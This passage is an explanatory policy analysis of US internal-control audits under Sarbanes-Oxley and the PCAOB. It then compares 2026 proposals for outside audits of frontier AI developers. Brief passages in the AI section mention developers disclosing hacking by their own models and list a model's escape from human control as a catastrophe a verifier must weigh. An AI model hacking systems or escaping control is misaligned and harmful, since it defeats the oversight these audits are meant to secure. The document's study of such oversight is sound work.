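It is unclear whether many companies still avoid the $75 million line. Dharmapala, in a 2022 study that the SEC cites, found companies bunching just below it from 2003 to 2009 but almost none doing so from 2010 to 2015. Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010, which should have made staying below the line more valuable. Perhaps companies had learned that the audit was cheaper than they feared, or that holding down their growth for years cost more than complying. The SEC expects that some companies might bunch below $2 billion instead if it moves the line there.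 A law that covers only AI developers above a certain revenue or amount of computing power would give developers the same incentive to stay below the threshold.

### Effects the threshold cannot measure

A comparison of companies worth around $75 million gives an estimate only for companies near that size. The SEC's 2026 proposal would exempt much larger ones. Of the 1,596 companies that would no longer need the control audit, 964 are now in the top category, which starts at $700 million. The SEC argues that analysts, journalists and large investors already watch these companies closely, so they need the audit less. It also concedes that their controls may be strong partly because auditors have been testing them, and that reliable accounts may matter more at a large company.

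Acquisitions provide some evidence on larger companies, because a company that buys another business may leave it out of the first control audit after the purchase. According to the magazine CFO, accounting professors studied 1,803 acquisitions by 925 companies subject to the control audit. CPA Practice Advisor (2019) reported that buyers that left the new business out were more likely to misstate their accounts the following year. Investors reacted more negatively to these exclusions after the PCAOB made control audits cheaper in 2007, perhaps because cost was no longer a good excuse. But the buyers chose whether to include the business. Those that had just bought a company with chaotic records had the most reason to leave it out, and they would have made more errors anyway.

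Studies of small companies also provide almost no evidence about rare, enormous frauds. If a fraud costing investors $50 billion would otherwise happen once every 20 years among the largest companies, and control audits halved the chance of it, the audits would save investors an average of $1.25 billion a year. No study of companies worth $75 million could detect this benefit, and even a study of the largest companies would need many decades of data.

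Companies that leave the stock market disappear from these samples. In a 2008 study cited by the SEC, Leuz and Triantis found a sharp rise in companies that "went dark" and attributed most of it to Sarbanes-Oxley. These companies stopped reporting to the SEC while their shares could still trade, and many were in distress or had poor prospects. Samples of the remaining companies would understate the cost of Section 404 if the companies that found it most expensive left, and would overstate its effectiveness if those with the worst controls left.

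The method also misses any benefit that both groups share, because it measures only the difference between them. For example, control audits may have made investors more willing to buy shares in general, and exempt companies could hire accountants who had learned elsewhere how to test controls.

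## Inspections, experiments and cases on checklist auditing

Bhaskar and colleagues found more misstatements at small companies whose auditors also audited the controls, perhaps because the auditors relied on controls they had tested badly. Critics of Section 404 complain more broadly that companies and auditors focus on producing evidence that controls exist and neglect whether the accounts are right. At the invented manufacturer, this would mean that the second manager signs every large invoice without reading it, the auditor counts the signatures, and both call the control effective.

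If the critics are right, auditors should do well at tasks a form can guide, such as collecting signatures, and badly at tasks that need judgment, such as deciding which controls matter.

### Where the criticism comes from

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the British accounting professor Michael Power, supplied much of the theory of checklist auditing. Power described how auditing spread in Britain during the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. An outside auditor can't easily judge surgery or teaching, so the auditor checks the organization's own system for monitoring quality, which Power called the control of control. The organization then arranges its work to leave records that an auditor can check. Staff may keep this paperwork separate from their real work, so that the audit changes nothing, or the paperwork may crowd out the real work.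 Power also thought audits are hard to discredit, because nobody can directly observe how much assurance they provide. A scandal therefore usually leads to calls for more auditing. His argument applies less fully to company accounts, because a financial auditor can also check many of the figures directly.

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the American law professor Kimberly Krawiec explained why a company might prefer controls that do little. She pointed out that US law often treats a company more leniently if it had a compliance program when an employee broke the law. A judge can see that the company has a code of conduct and a training course, but not whether they affect anyone's behavior. The company can therefore reduce its liability with a program that looks good and prevents little. Lawyers and consultants who sell such programs also have an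 interest in presenting them as legally required. Section 404(b) partly addresses this problem by making an outside auditor test whether the controls operate, but the company pays that auditor.

### How the PCAOB reversed its first standard

The first standard for control audits, the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2* (AS 2), took effect in 2004. It required so much testing that many auditors worked through every process in the company, important or not. In May 2005 the PCAOB told them to fit their plans to each client's risks instead of using standard checklists. It then assessed the audits' efficiency in its 2006 inspections and concluded that the audits were inefficient and too expensive (DeFond and Lennox, 2015, *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*). In 2007 it replaced AS 2 with Auditing Standard No. 5 (AS 5), now numbered AS 2201.

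| | AS 2 (2004) | AS 5 (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the opinion | Management's assessment, and the controls themselves | The controls only |
| Results from earlier years | Each year's evidence had to stand alone | The auditor may test less where past results were good and little has changed |
| Walkthroughs | At least one for every major class of transactions | Often the best method, but not compulsory |
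| Testing by the company's own staff | The auditor's own work had to supply the principal evidence | The auditor may use more of it where risk is low |
| Companies with many locations | Tests had to cover a large portion of the company | Tests follow the risk at each location |

At the hypothetical manufacturer, an auditor working under AS 2 might have tested the second approval, the bookkeeper's coding of each invoice, the department manager's sign-off and the filing of the paperwork. Under AS 5, the auditor can identify which of these would stop a $5 million error and test only that one, the second approval.

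The critics were therefore largely right about AS 2, and the regulator agreed within three years. But some of the extra work may have been useful, since Schroeder and Shepardson found that controls at audited companies got relatively worse after the change.

According to DeFond and Lennox, the SEC also suspected that complacent auditors might explain part of the fall in reported material weaknesses after 2005. The PCAOB told its inspectors to start looking more closely at control audits in 2010.

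### What the inspectors found

PCAOB inspectors read the auditor's working papers for selected parts of an audit. The PCAOB's *Observations from 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012) covers 309 combined audits of accounts and controls by eight US firms, mostly for fiscal years ending in 2009. In 46 of them, or 15 percent, the firm issued its opinion on the controls without enough evidence. In another 50, inspectors found less serious problems with the control audit. The share of audits with opinions issued without enough evidence rose to about 22 percent in the 2011 inspections.

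These findings concern the auditor's evidence, so the company's controls may still have been sound and its accounts correct. In 39 of the 46 audits, the audit firm also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts. Auditors had often reduced their direct checks of the figures because they relied on controls they had not tested properly, as may have happened at the companies that Bhaskar and colleagues studied.

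The most common failures fit the critics' description fairly well. Auditors did not identify and test the controls that addressed the main risks. They accepted reports from the company's computer systems without testing whether the reports were accurate. They tested a control mid-year and did too little to check whether it still worked at year-end.

They also had trouble with management reviews, such as a monthly comparison of spending with the budget. An auditor can easily confirm that the invented manufacturer's finance chief signed the comparison every month. But the control's value depends on how large a difference he would investigate, and the auditor cannot learn that from the signature.

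The PCAOB's staff attributed the failures to poor application of the risk-based approach, staff cuts and workload, inadequate training, and poor communication with the firms' own computer specialists. Only the first is clearly a case of checklist thinking; an overworked auditor, for example, would miss things even without a checklist.

Jeanette Franzel of the PCAOB gave figures for the Big Four, the four largest accounting firms, in her 2015 speech *Current Issues, Trends, and Open Questions In Audits of Internal Control*. The percentages in the middle column are calculated from her counts.

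| Inspection year | Inspected Big Four audits with any published deficiency | Big Four control audits with a published deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 32% | 16% |
| 2011 | 36% | 23% |
| 2012 | 37% | 32% |
| 2013 | 39% | 36% |

The share of control audits with a deficiency more than doubled, while the share of audits with any deficiency rose by only about a fifth. In 2010 about half of the deficient audits had a problem with the control work, and by 2013 nine in ten did. Inspectors were examining controls more closely during these years, which probably explains much of the increase, rather than a sharp decline in the quality of the work.

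In the 2014 inspections, the rate for control audits fell to 30 percent, according to the PCAOB's *Update on Trends and Issues in Audits of Internal Control* (2016). Auditors had become better at testing the design and operation of the controls they selected, but had made no progress in selecting the right ones. The critics would predict this pattern, because a better form can help staff test a control but doesn't help them identify which control would prevent a material error.

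Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka reached a similar conclusion in *Exploring the Auditor's Role in Internal Control Misreporting*, using confidential PCAOB data on companies' control flaws and on deficiencies in the audits. One important reason material weaknesses went unreported was that auditors had failed to detect the relevant controls. Auditors' incentives and a lack of expertise in control audits seemed to contribute. They recommend giving this work to more experienced auditors with better incentives, which is a different remedy from cutting the amount of testing.

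### Whether inspections improved the audits

DeFond and Lennox (2017) tested whether audit firms issued more adverse opinions on internal controls after a critical inspection report. If inspectors only pushed auditors toward paperwork, a critical report should add documentation without changing their opinions. They used control reports for fiscal years 2010 to 2013 and calculated the share of each firm's inspected audits that had a deficiency in the control work. They controlled for permanent differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year.

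Firms did become more critical of their clients. The predicted chance that a client would receive an adverse opinion was 5.2 percent for a firm near the top of the range of deficiency rates, compared with 2.0 percent for a firm near the bottom.

DeFond and Lennox give several reasons to doubt that the auditors were protecting themselves by failing more companies regardless of the facts. After a critical inspection report, auditors were more likely to issue adverse opinions to companies whose accounts for the same year were misstated. Firms that issued more adverse opinions did not receive better inspection reports later, so they had little to gain from harshness alone. Audit fees also rose, which suggests extra work, although the increase was statistically significant only for the large firms that the PCAOB inspects every year.

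The study is good evidence that inspections made control audits more thorough, but it does not show that all the extra work was useful. Franzel had heard of auditors adding work of little value and telling clients it was necessary "because of PCAOB inspections", and she believed this probably happened in some cases. She also knew of cases in which further work after an inspection revealed a material weakness, and the auditor had to replace a favorable opinion with an adverse one. Companies filed 33 such corrected opinions for 2013, up from 22 for 2011, and a number of them arose during or after an inspection.

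Audit fees are a rough measure of how much extra work auditors did. Among companies with a control audit, the median fee rose by about 4 percent in 2014, compared with about 3 percent for all companies whose fees Franzel's staff examined, and the rates had been similar in earlier years. If inspections caused a large and widespread increase in paperwork, auditors either did not charge for it or made savings elsewhere.

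Auditors are less convinced that inspectors identify real failures. In interviews that DeFond and Lennox cite, auditors said critical findings often reflected a difference in professional judgment. Some also say they did the work but failed to record it. The PCAOB's policy is to look for other persuasive evidence of the work before counting a missing record as a deficiency, but not to accept an auditor's spoken assurance alone. That seems right, since the same rule applies to the companies that auditors examine.

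### The sharp fall in deficiency rates

The PCAOB now publishes an overall rate that covers audits of both accounts and controls, so it is not comparable with the 15 and 22 percent for control audits. According to PCAOB figures, the rate for all inspected firms reached 46 percent in 2023. It then fell to 38 percent in 2024 and 23 percent in 2025 (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). The 2025 figure comes from inspections of parts of 780 audits by 143 firms.

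Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* reports that the Big Four's rate rose from 12 percent in 2020 to 26 percent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 percent in 2024. In 2025 it was 8 percent. Deloitte and Ernst & Young were at 5 percent each, PwC at 9 percent and KPMG at 13 percent, while the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were still at 34 and 33 percent, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

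None of these figures is an estimate of the share of all audits that are deficient. Inspectors choose some audits at random but most for their risk, and they concentrate on the difficult parts of each audit, as a board member explains in the PCAOB's *In the Arena*. For example, if 20 percent of audits are risky, and 30 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest are deficient, the true rate is 10 percent. But if four in five inspected audits are risky, the inspectors will report 25 percent. Changing how they choose audits would change the published rate even if auditors worked as before.

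The 2025 results have also raised doubts about the inspectors. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a PCAOB lawyer, calculates that the Big Four's improvement had a 1 in 14,000 chance of being random. Continuing the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14 to 17 percent. He suspects that the regulator has become more lenient since the SEC replaced most of its board and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can challenge draft findings before publication, first with the board and then with the SEC, and the law keeps those challenges secret. The four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier. Kramer admits that his explanation is speculative.

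Favoritism toward the most powerful firms cannot explain the whole decline. Jha reports an even larger fall, from 52 to 18 percent, among US firms that audit more than 100 companies but are outside the global networks. The rate for foreign members of those networks rose slightly, from 24 to 26 percent, which is evidence against a more lenient approach to everyone. Before the new chair took office in February 2026, the PCAOB's acting chair had also reported improvement at the largest firms in preliminary 2025 results. In October 2026 the new chair said that the board was still trying to identify what had produced the results. Until it does, the fall from 20 to 8 percent is weak evidence that audits have improved by that much.

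### How management's opinion sways the auditor

In a control audit, management normally assesses the controls and rates the severity of any problems before the auditor reaches a conclusion. Earley, Hoffman and Joe (2008), in *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments*, tested experimentally whether management's rating affects the auditor's. They asked auditors to assess control problems under AS 2 and varied what the auditors knew about management's ratings.

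Seeing management's rating moved the auditors' own ratings toward it. The auditors were unable to ignore what they had seen, an effect psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Deliberately using the rating as evidence might have been reasonable, since managers know their company well, but the auditors were not doing that.

Earley and colleagues then had auditors evaluate, and write down, how likely the flaw was to cause an error in the accounts and how large the error could be. This reduced management's influence. The result matters for critics of paperwork because the documentation requirement improved the auditors' judgment by making them work through how serious the flaw was. A form that asked only whether management had rated the flaw would probably have made their judgment worse.

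An experiment can't reproduce all the pressures of a real audit, in which the auditor's firm wants to keep the client and managers argue with the auditor. Franzel had heard that auditors find it hard to persuade a client that it has a material weakness if there has been no material misstatement, although the standard doesn't require a misstatement for a weakness to be material. These pressures would probably strengthen the effect the experiment measured.

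Bedard and Graham (2011) studied real audits in *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies*, using audit firms' confidential files from the early years of Section 404. Auditors had found about three quarters of the control flaws that companies had not yet repaired, mostly by testing controls rather than by checking the figures. Managers tended to rate flaws as less serious than the auditors did.

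Control tests uncovered most of these flaws, which is evidence against the claim that such tests are an empty ritual. An auditor who checked only the figures would have missed many of the flaws. But the three-quarters figure probably exaggerates the auditors' contribution, because managers had time to find and repair flaws before the auditor arrived, and the count would omit those. This may explain why Kinney and Shepardson found that management's own assessments revealed almost as much as audits did at small companies.

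Together, the files and the experiment suggest that managers rate their own flaws too leniently, and that auditors who have seen those ratings lean toward them in their own. A company could then receive a favorable opinion even though the auditor had found the flaw and tested it properly.

### Wells Fargo and the limits of the subject

In September 2016 Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, agreed to pay $185 million in penalties because employees trying to meet sales targets had opened accounts without customers' permission. The bank's first review identified about two million deposit and credit card accounts that might have been unauthorized. The bank had fired about 5,300 people over five years. KPMG had audited the bank throughout that period and given favorable opinions on its controls.

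Several senators asked KPMG how it had missed this. The firm replied that it had known of improper sales practices and was satisfied that the right managers knew too. It considered that the misconduct involved no key control over financial reporting and that the sums were too small to affect the accounts significantly. The bank had identified about $2.6 million in fees to refund, while its profit in 2015 alone was about $23 billion.

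KPMG's answer is defensible under the law. The controls that failed were meant to protect customers, and Section 404 covers only controls over financial reporting. A small sum can be material if it conceals something illegal, but the bank recorded the fees it received, and those records can be accurate even if the fees were improperly earned.

Investors were still misled, because Wells Fargo had promoted the number of products it sold per household as proof that its strategy worked, and the unauthorized accounts had inflated that number. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle federal investigations, including $500 million over the SEC's charge that it had misled investors. The sales figure appeared in management's account of the business, which a control audit does not cover.

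The Wells Fargo case is therefore poor evidence that auditors merely follow checklists, because more careful work on the same controls would not have exposed the fake accounts. It is better evidence of how little the public understands what the audit covers. An investor who read that the bank had effective internal controls could easily have concluded that it was preventing employee misconduct.

### Macy's and the hidden delivery bills

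The failure at Macy's, the department store chain, did concern the accounts. In November 2024 the company announced that one employee had been hiding some of the cost of delivering small packages since late 2021. The final total hidden was $151 million, out of more than $4 billion in delivery costs over the period. Macy's investigation found that the employee, who took no money, had acted alone and had made false entries to conceal an earlier mistake.

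A company records delivery costs before all the carriers' bills arrive, so it has to estimate what it still owes. The employee entered estimates that were too low. Spread evenly over 12 quarters, the hidden amount is about $13 million a quarter, or 3.5 percent of delivery costs. A manager who compared each quarter with the one before would have seen nothing unusual, because every quarter was wrong by a similar amount. Comparing the recorded debt with the bills that later arrived should have exposed the gap.

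KPMG, which also audited Macy's, gave favorable opinions on the company's controls for three consecutive fiscal years while this was happening. Macy's later concluded that it had a material weakness. The public record does not show how KPMG tested the relevant controls, so outsiders cannot tell whether it relied on signatures or did careful work and was deceived. But the missing protection was an ordinary one, since control audits exist to find risks such as an employee who can both estimate a debt and adjust the records that would reveal the error. The scheme did not require collusion or orders from senior executives, which are the usual excuses when a control audit misses a fraud.

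### KPMG and the inspection list

The PCAOB does not tell audit firms far in advance which audits it will inspect. In 2015 KPMG, whose inspection results were then poor, hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information about upcoming inspections. Over the next two years, other PCAOB employees passed on more lists of audits due for inspection. Senior KPMG partners used the lists to arrange new reviews of those audits after the firm had issued its opinions, while the auditors could still complete the files.

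KPMG reported the scheme to the authorities in 2017 after a partner raised concerns, and it dismissed those responsible. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019 and also found that KPMG auditors had shared answers to internal training tests. Some had altered the testing software so they could pass with fewer than a quarter of the answers correct.

This case supports Power's theory more directly than the other two. KPMG's partners wanted better inspection results and found a way to get them without improving the firm's audits in general. Some staff also manipulated tests of their auditing knowledge, so the scores no longer showed whether they understood auditing.

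Auditors can adapt to inspection without breaking any rules. Audit firms also inspect their own work, and *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, a study that the PCAOB has publicized, reports that audit teams can often predict which of their audits the firm will choose and work harder on those. If the rating is good, they return to their previous level of effort the next year. If it is bad, they work harder on that client's later audits, and the client's accounts improve, provided that the PCAOB has not found the firm's inspection program deficient. Random selection would make it harder for auditors to concentrate their effort on the audits they expect to be inspected, but inspectors would spend more of their time on low-risk audits.

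### What the paperwork is for

Nobody can repair a control without some documentation. The invented manufacturer could fix its payment software because its records showed which invoice lacked a second approval and who had been on leave. Without a record of who should approve what, the auditor would have found one odd payment but not the reason for it. Inspectors depend on the auditor's files in the same way.

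The former PCAOB board member writing for the Cato Institute accepts that inspections are necessary but thinks they give auditors the wrong incentives, because inspectors find deficiencies when an auditor cannot show that a particular procedure took place, even if the auditor reached the right conclusion by other means. Her evidence is that deficiency rates rose while restatements fell. Deficiency rates have since fallen too, which weakens her argument.

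Reaching the right conclusion is also a low standard. Serious restatements are rare, so an auditor who approved every set of accounts without opening the files would usually be right. Inspectors therefore have to examine how the auditor reached the conclusion.

Even so, inspectors can choose what to emphasize. The audit firm RSM asked the PCAOB to focus on whether auditors used sound judgment in critical areas instead of on "documentation formalities", according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). RSM would benefit from fewer findings, but its request fits the evidence from 2014, when auditors were improving at everything except choosing controls.

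The board, however, now wants to build inspections around the systems that audit firms use to ensure the quality of their work, and many firms support this. The former board member would likewise inspect fewer individual audits at any firm whose quality system proved effective. This could save money and correct underlying problems that affect many audits at once. It would also move inspectors further from the accounts, toward what Power called the control of control. At KPMG, the head of the department responsible for audit quality was among the partners who used the leaked lists.

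## Laws and proposals for auditing AI developers' controls

In 2026, a White House accord, an Illinois law and a bill in Congress all provided for outside auditors at AI developers, but the three would have them check different things. Suppose a developer has published a safety framework, which explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. In the framework, the developer promises that staff will test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and that a second team will approve the results before release.

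An auditor could test the control by checking whether the second approval would stop a dangerous release and whether the team really gave it. An auditor could instead check compliance, meaning whether the developer kept every promise in the framework, but a developer that promises little may comply fully and still release a dangerous model. Or an auditor could judge whether the tests and limits are adequate, which requires deciding how much risk is acceptable.

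The accord calls for a check on controls. Illinois requires a check on compliance, and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require one through an annual audit. Under both, the developer writes most of the standard it has to meet. For the largest developers, the bill would also require a judgment of adequacy.

| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier |
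|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary pledge | Law; audits from January 2028 | Bill in committee | Bill in committee |
| Who is audited | Six signatories | Large frontier developers | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Standard | Whether controls work | Compliance, chiefly with the developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
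| How often | No interval announced | Yearly | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Access | No terms announced | Set by the law | Everything reasonably necessary | Everything reasonably necessary, on request |
| Who chooses and pays | The company | The developer | The developer; the fee may not depend on the result | The developer, from verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department |
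| What is published | No plan announced | The law has publication rules | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report |
| What follows a bad result | A board committee sees to repairs | Penalties for violations | Up to $1 million per violation per day | A report to the government; an emergency order if the danger is imminent |

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI, on September 29, 2026. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four steps:

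1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls operate as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
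4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that repairs happen.

Each step has a counterpart in corporate accounting: management's controls, the internal audit department, the control audit and the audit committee. None of the steps corresponds to the executives' personal certifications, the published audit opinion or the PCAOB.

The signatories face no legal penalty for breaking the accord. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other." American audit firms policed each other in much the same way until 2002, when Congress gave the job to the PCAOB. The accord leaves room for a similar change: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Rugaber, Weissert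 and Kinnard (2026) add in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had promised to.

Trump put a task force called the Super Intelligence Force in charge of the accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chaired the SEC when it widened the exemptions from the control audit in 2020. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but in October it told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

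The accord itself had no dates. On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

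The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Oddly, the companies will also hire them a month before having to settle the standards they are supposed to apply. In accounting, the COSO criteria were already ten years old when Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley.

The auditor's task may also have changed. In September, it was to assess whether the controls were working. Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety." This may only be loose wording, but the two jobs are different. An outside laboratory could test a model for dangerous abilities without learning who at the company can overrule a failed test.

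Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, criticized the accord for relying so heavily on self-policing after several developers had disclosed hacking by their own models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters the accord was "a start," according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### Illinois: a yearly audit by law

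Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it also adds to a patchwork of state laws.

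The Illinois thresholds closely follow those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. Developers have about 18 months between the signing and the first audit year. Public companies had a little over two years between Sarbanes-Oxley and the first control audits, and they already had auditors and an accepted set of criteria.

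The auditor mainly checks whether the developer complies with its own framework, which the developer must publish and update every year. The law prescribes the framework's topics, but the developer decides what to promise on each. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a framework must address how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its systems, governs itself internally, uses outside evaluators and handles the risks of using its own models in-house. The law also has rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the audit results.

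Illinois also requires developers to report to state officials between yearly audits, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Employees get protection against retaliation and confidential channels for raising safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

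### California: rules for the auditors

On September 9, 2026, California's governor approved SB 813, a law on "independent verification organizations," which are outside bodies qualified to check AI systems. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the law directs the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will develop standards and procedures for these organizations. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is only 1,669 words long.

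Earlier versions of the bill were more ambitious. One from 2025 would have given developers certified by an approved body a defense against some lawsuits. A later version, analyzed by the California State Assembly, would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. It defined a "covered audit" as either a check on compliance with state law or an assessment against an "advanced safety standard," so audits could have tested developers against more than their own promises.

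A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not listed from offering or conducting an AI audit. CIO Dive reports that the registry comes with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. As the Coalition describes them, neither law requires a developer to have an audit. But most leading American developers are headquartered in California, so an auditor hired under the White House accord or the Illinois law may have to register there.

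Together the two laws begin to provide for two of the PCAOB's functions, registering auditors and setting standards for them. The PCAOB also inspects auditors' work, and its inspections revealed the flaws in many control audits.

The Coalition, an advocacy group whose staff testified for the California bills, compares the new auditors to accounting firms, which it says assure markets that Apple's and IBM's quarterly reports are true. This overstates what accounting firms do, because they do not audit quarterly figures. The Coalition also counts Virginia among the states that have laid foundations for AI audits, but Virginia has so far only ordered a legislative commission to study how to license auditors.

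### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of these schemes. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse, so the bill's prospects look poor.

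The bill sets tiers for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers in each tier have that tier's duties and those of every lower tier.

| Tier | Revenue over the past 36 months | Spending on AI development over the past 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
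| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework; annual compliance audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Because the bill counts spending as well as revenue, it would require an audit of a heavily funded developer with few customers, whose revenue might be too low to meet the Illinois thresholds. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them.

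#### The annual audit

A large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to examine whether it had complied with its own framework. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so the developer would not have full control over the standard. The auditor would report any material departure from the framework, explain the reasons for it, and suggest improvements.

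The report must also contain "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls," including whether the company has named senior people responsible for carrying out the framework and given them enough power to do it. This provision is the bill's closest match to Section 404(b), although the auditor would not have to give a single verdict on whether the controls are effective.

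The developer pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the findings. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. PCAOB inspectors judge accountants largely by the files they keep, so a ban on copying could leave a later reviewer of an AI audit with little to inspect.

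Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets, security details and its "risk-prevention mechanisms," but it must explain each redaction and send the government an unredacted copy of what it published. A broad reading of "risk-prevention mechanisms" would cover most of what an auditor of safety controls writes about.

If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the minimum requirements for frameworks would be due by June 30, 2027, and existing large developers would have until January 1, 2028 to publish a framework and hire the auditor. An auditor hired on the day the framework was published would have no record of compliance to examine. Like the accord, the bill sets a deadline for hiring the auditor but not for finishing the first audit.

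#### The licensed verifier

The second layer applies only to very large developers. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the under secretary. Before granting a license, the under secretary would have to find that the organization is independent of the AI industry and that its proposed methods are adequate. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. It must result from a weapon the model helped create, a crime or cyberattack the model carried out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from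 human control.

This is much harder to judge than whether two people signed an invoice. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits, with a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the model passes. A colleague who puts the chance at 5 percent calculates an expected damage of $250 billion and has to fail it. Nobody can currently measure such probabilities well enough to say which of them is right.

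The verifier would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. Accountants have no duty to report to both at once, and they discuss their findings with the company long before anyone else sees them. The verifier's report would have to identify any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness." The bill takes "material weakness" from Section 404 without defining it, so the under secretary or the courts would have to decide what the term means for a safety program.

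The developer then has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond to the recommendations. The verifier has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is enough, and the developer must send this opinion to the government within 30 days of receiving the original report. If new information invalidates an earlier favorable finding, the verifier must report that within a week. A control audit, by contrast, assesses controls as of the last day of the fiscal year.

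A developer would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or misleading the government about its response. One violation that continued for a year could cost $365 million, about a fifth of annual revenue for a company at the bottom of the tier. But rejecting a recommendation is not a listed violation. A developer could answer that it intends to change little, and the government would then receive the verifier's unfavorable opinion. Similarly, under Section 404 a company must disclose a material weakness but is not fined simply for having one.

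If the danger were imminent, the verifier would have 72 hours to refer the case to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 unless renewed, and disobeying an order could bring fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. By contrast, an auditor's finding under Section 404 cannot lead to an order that stops a company from selling its product.

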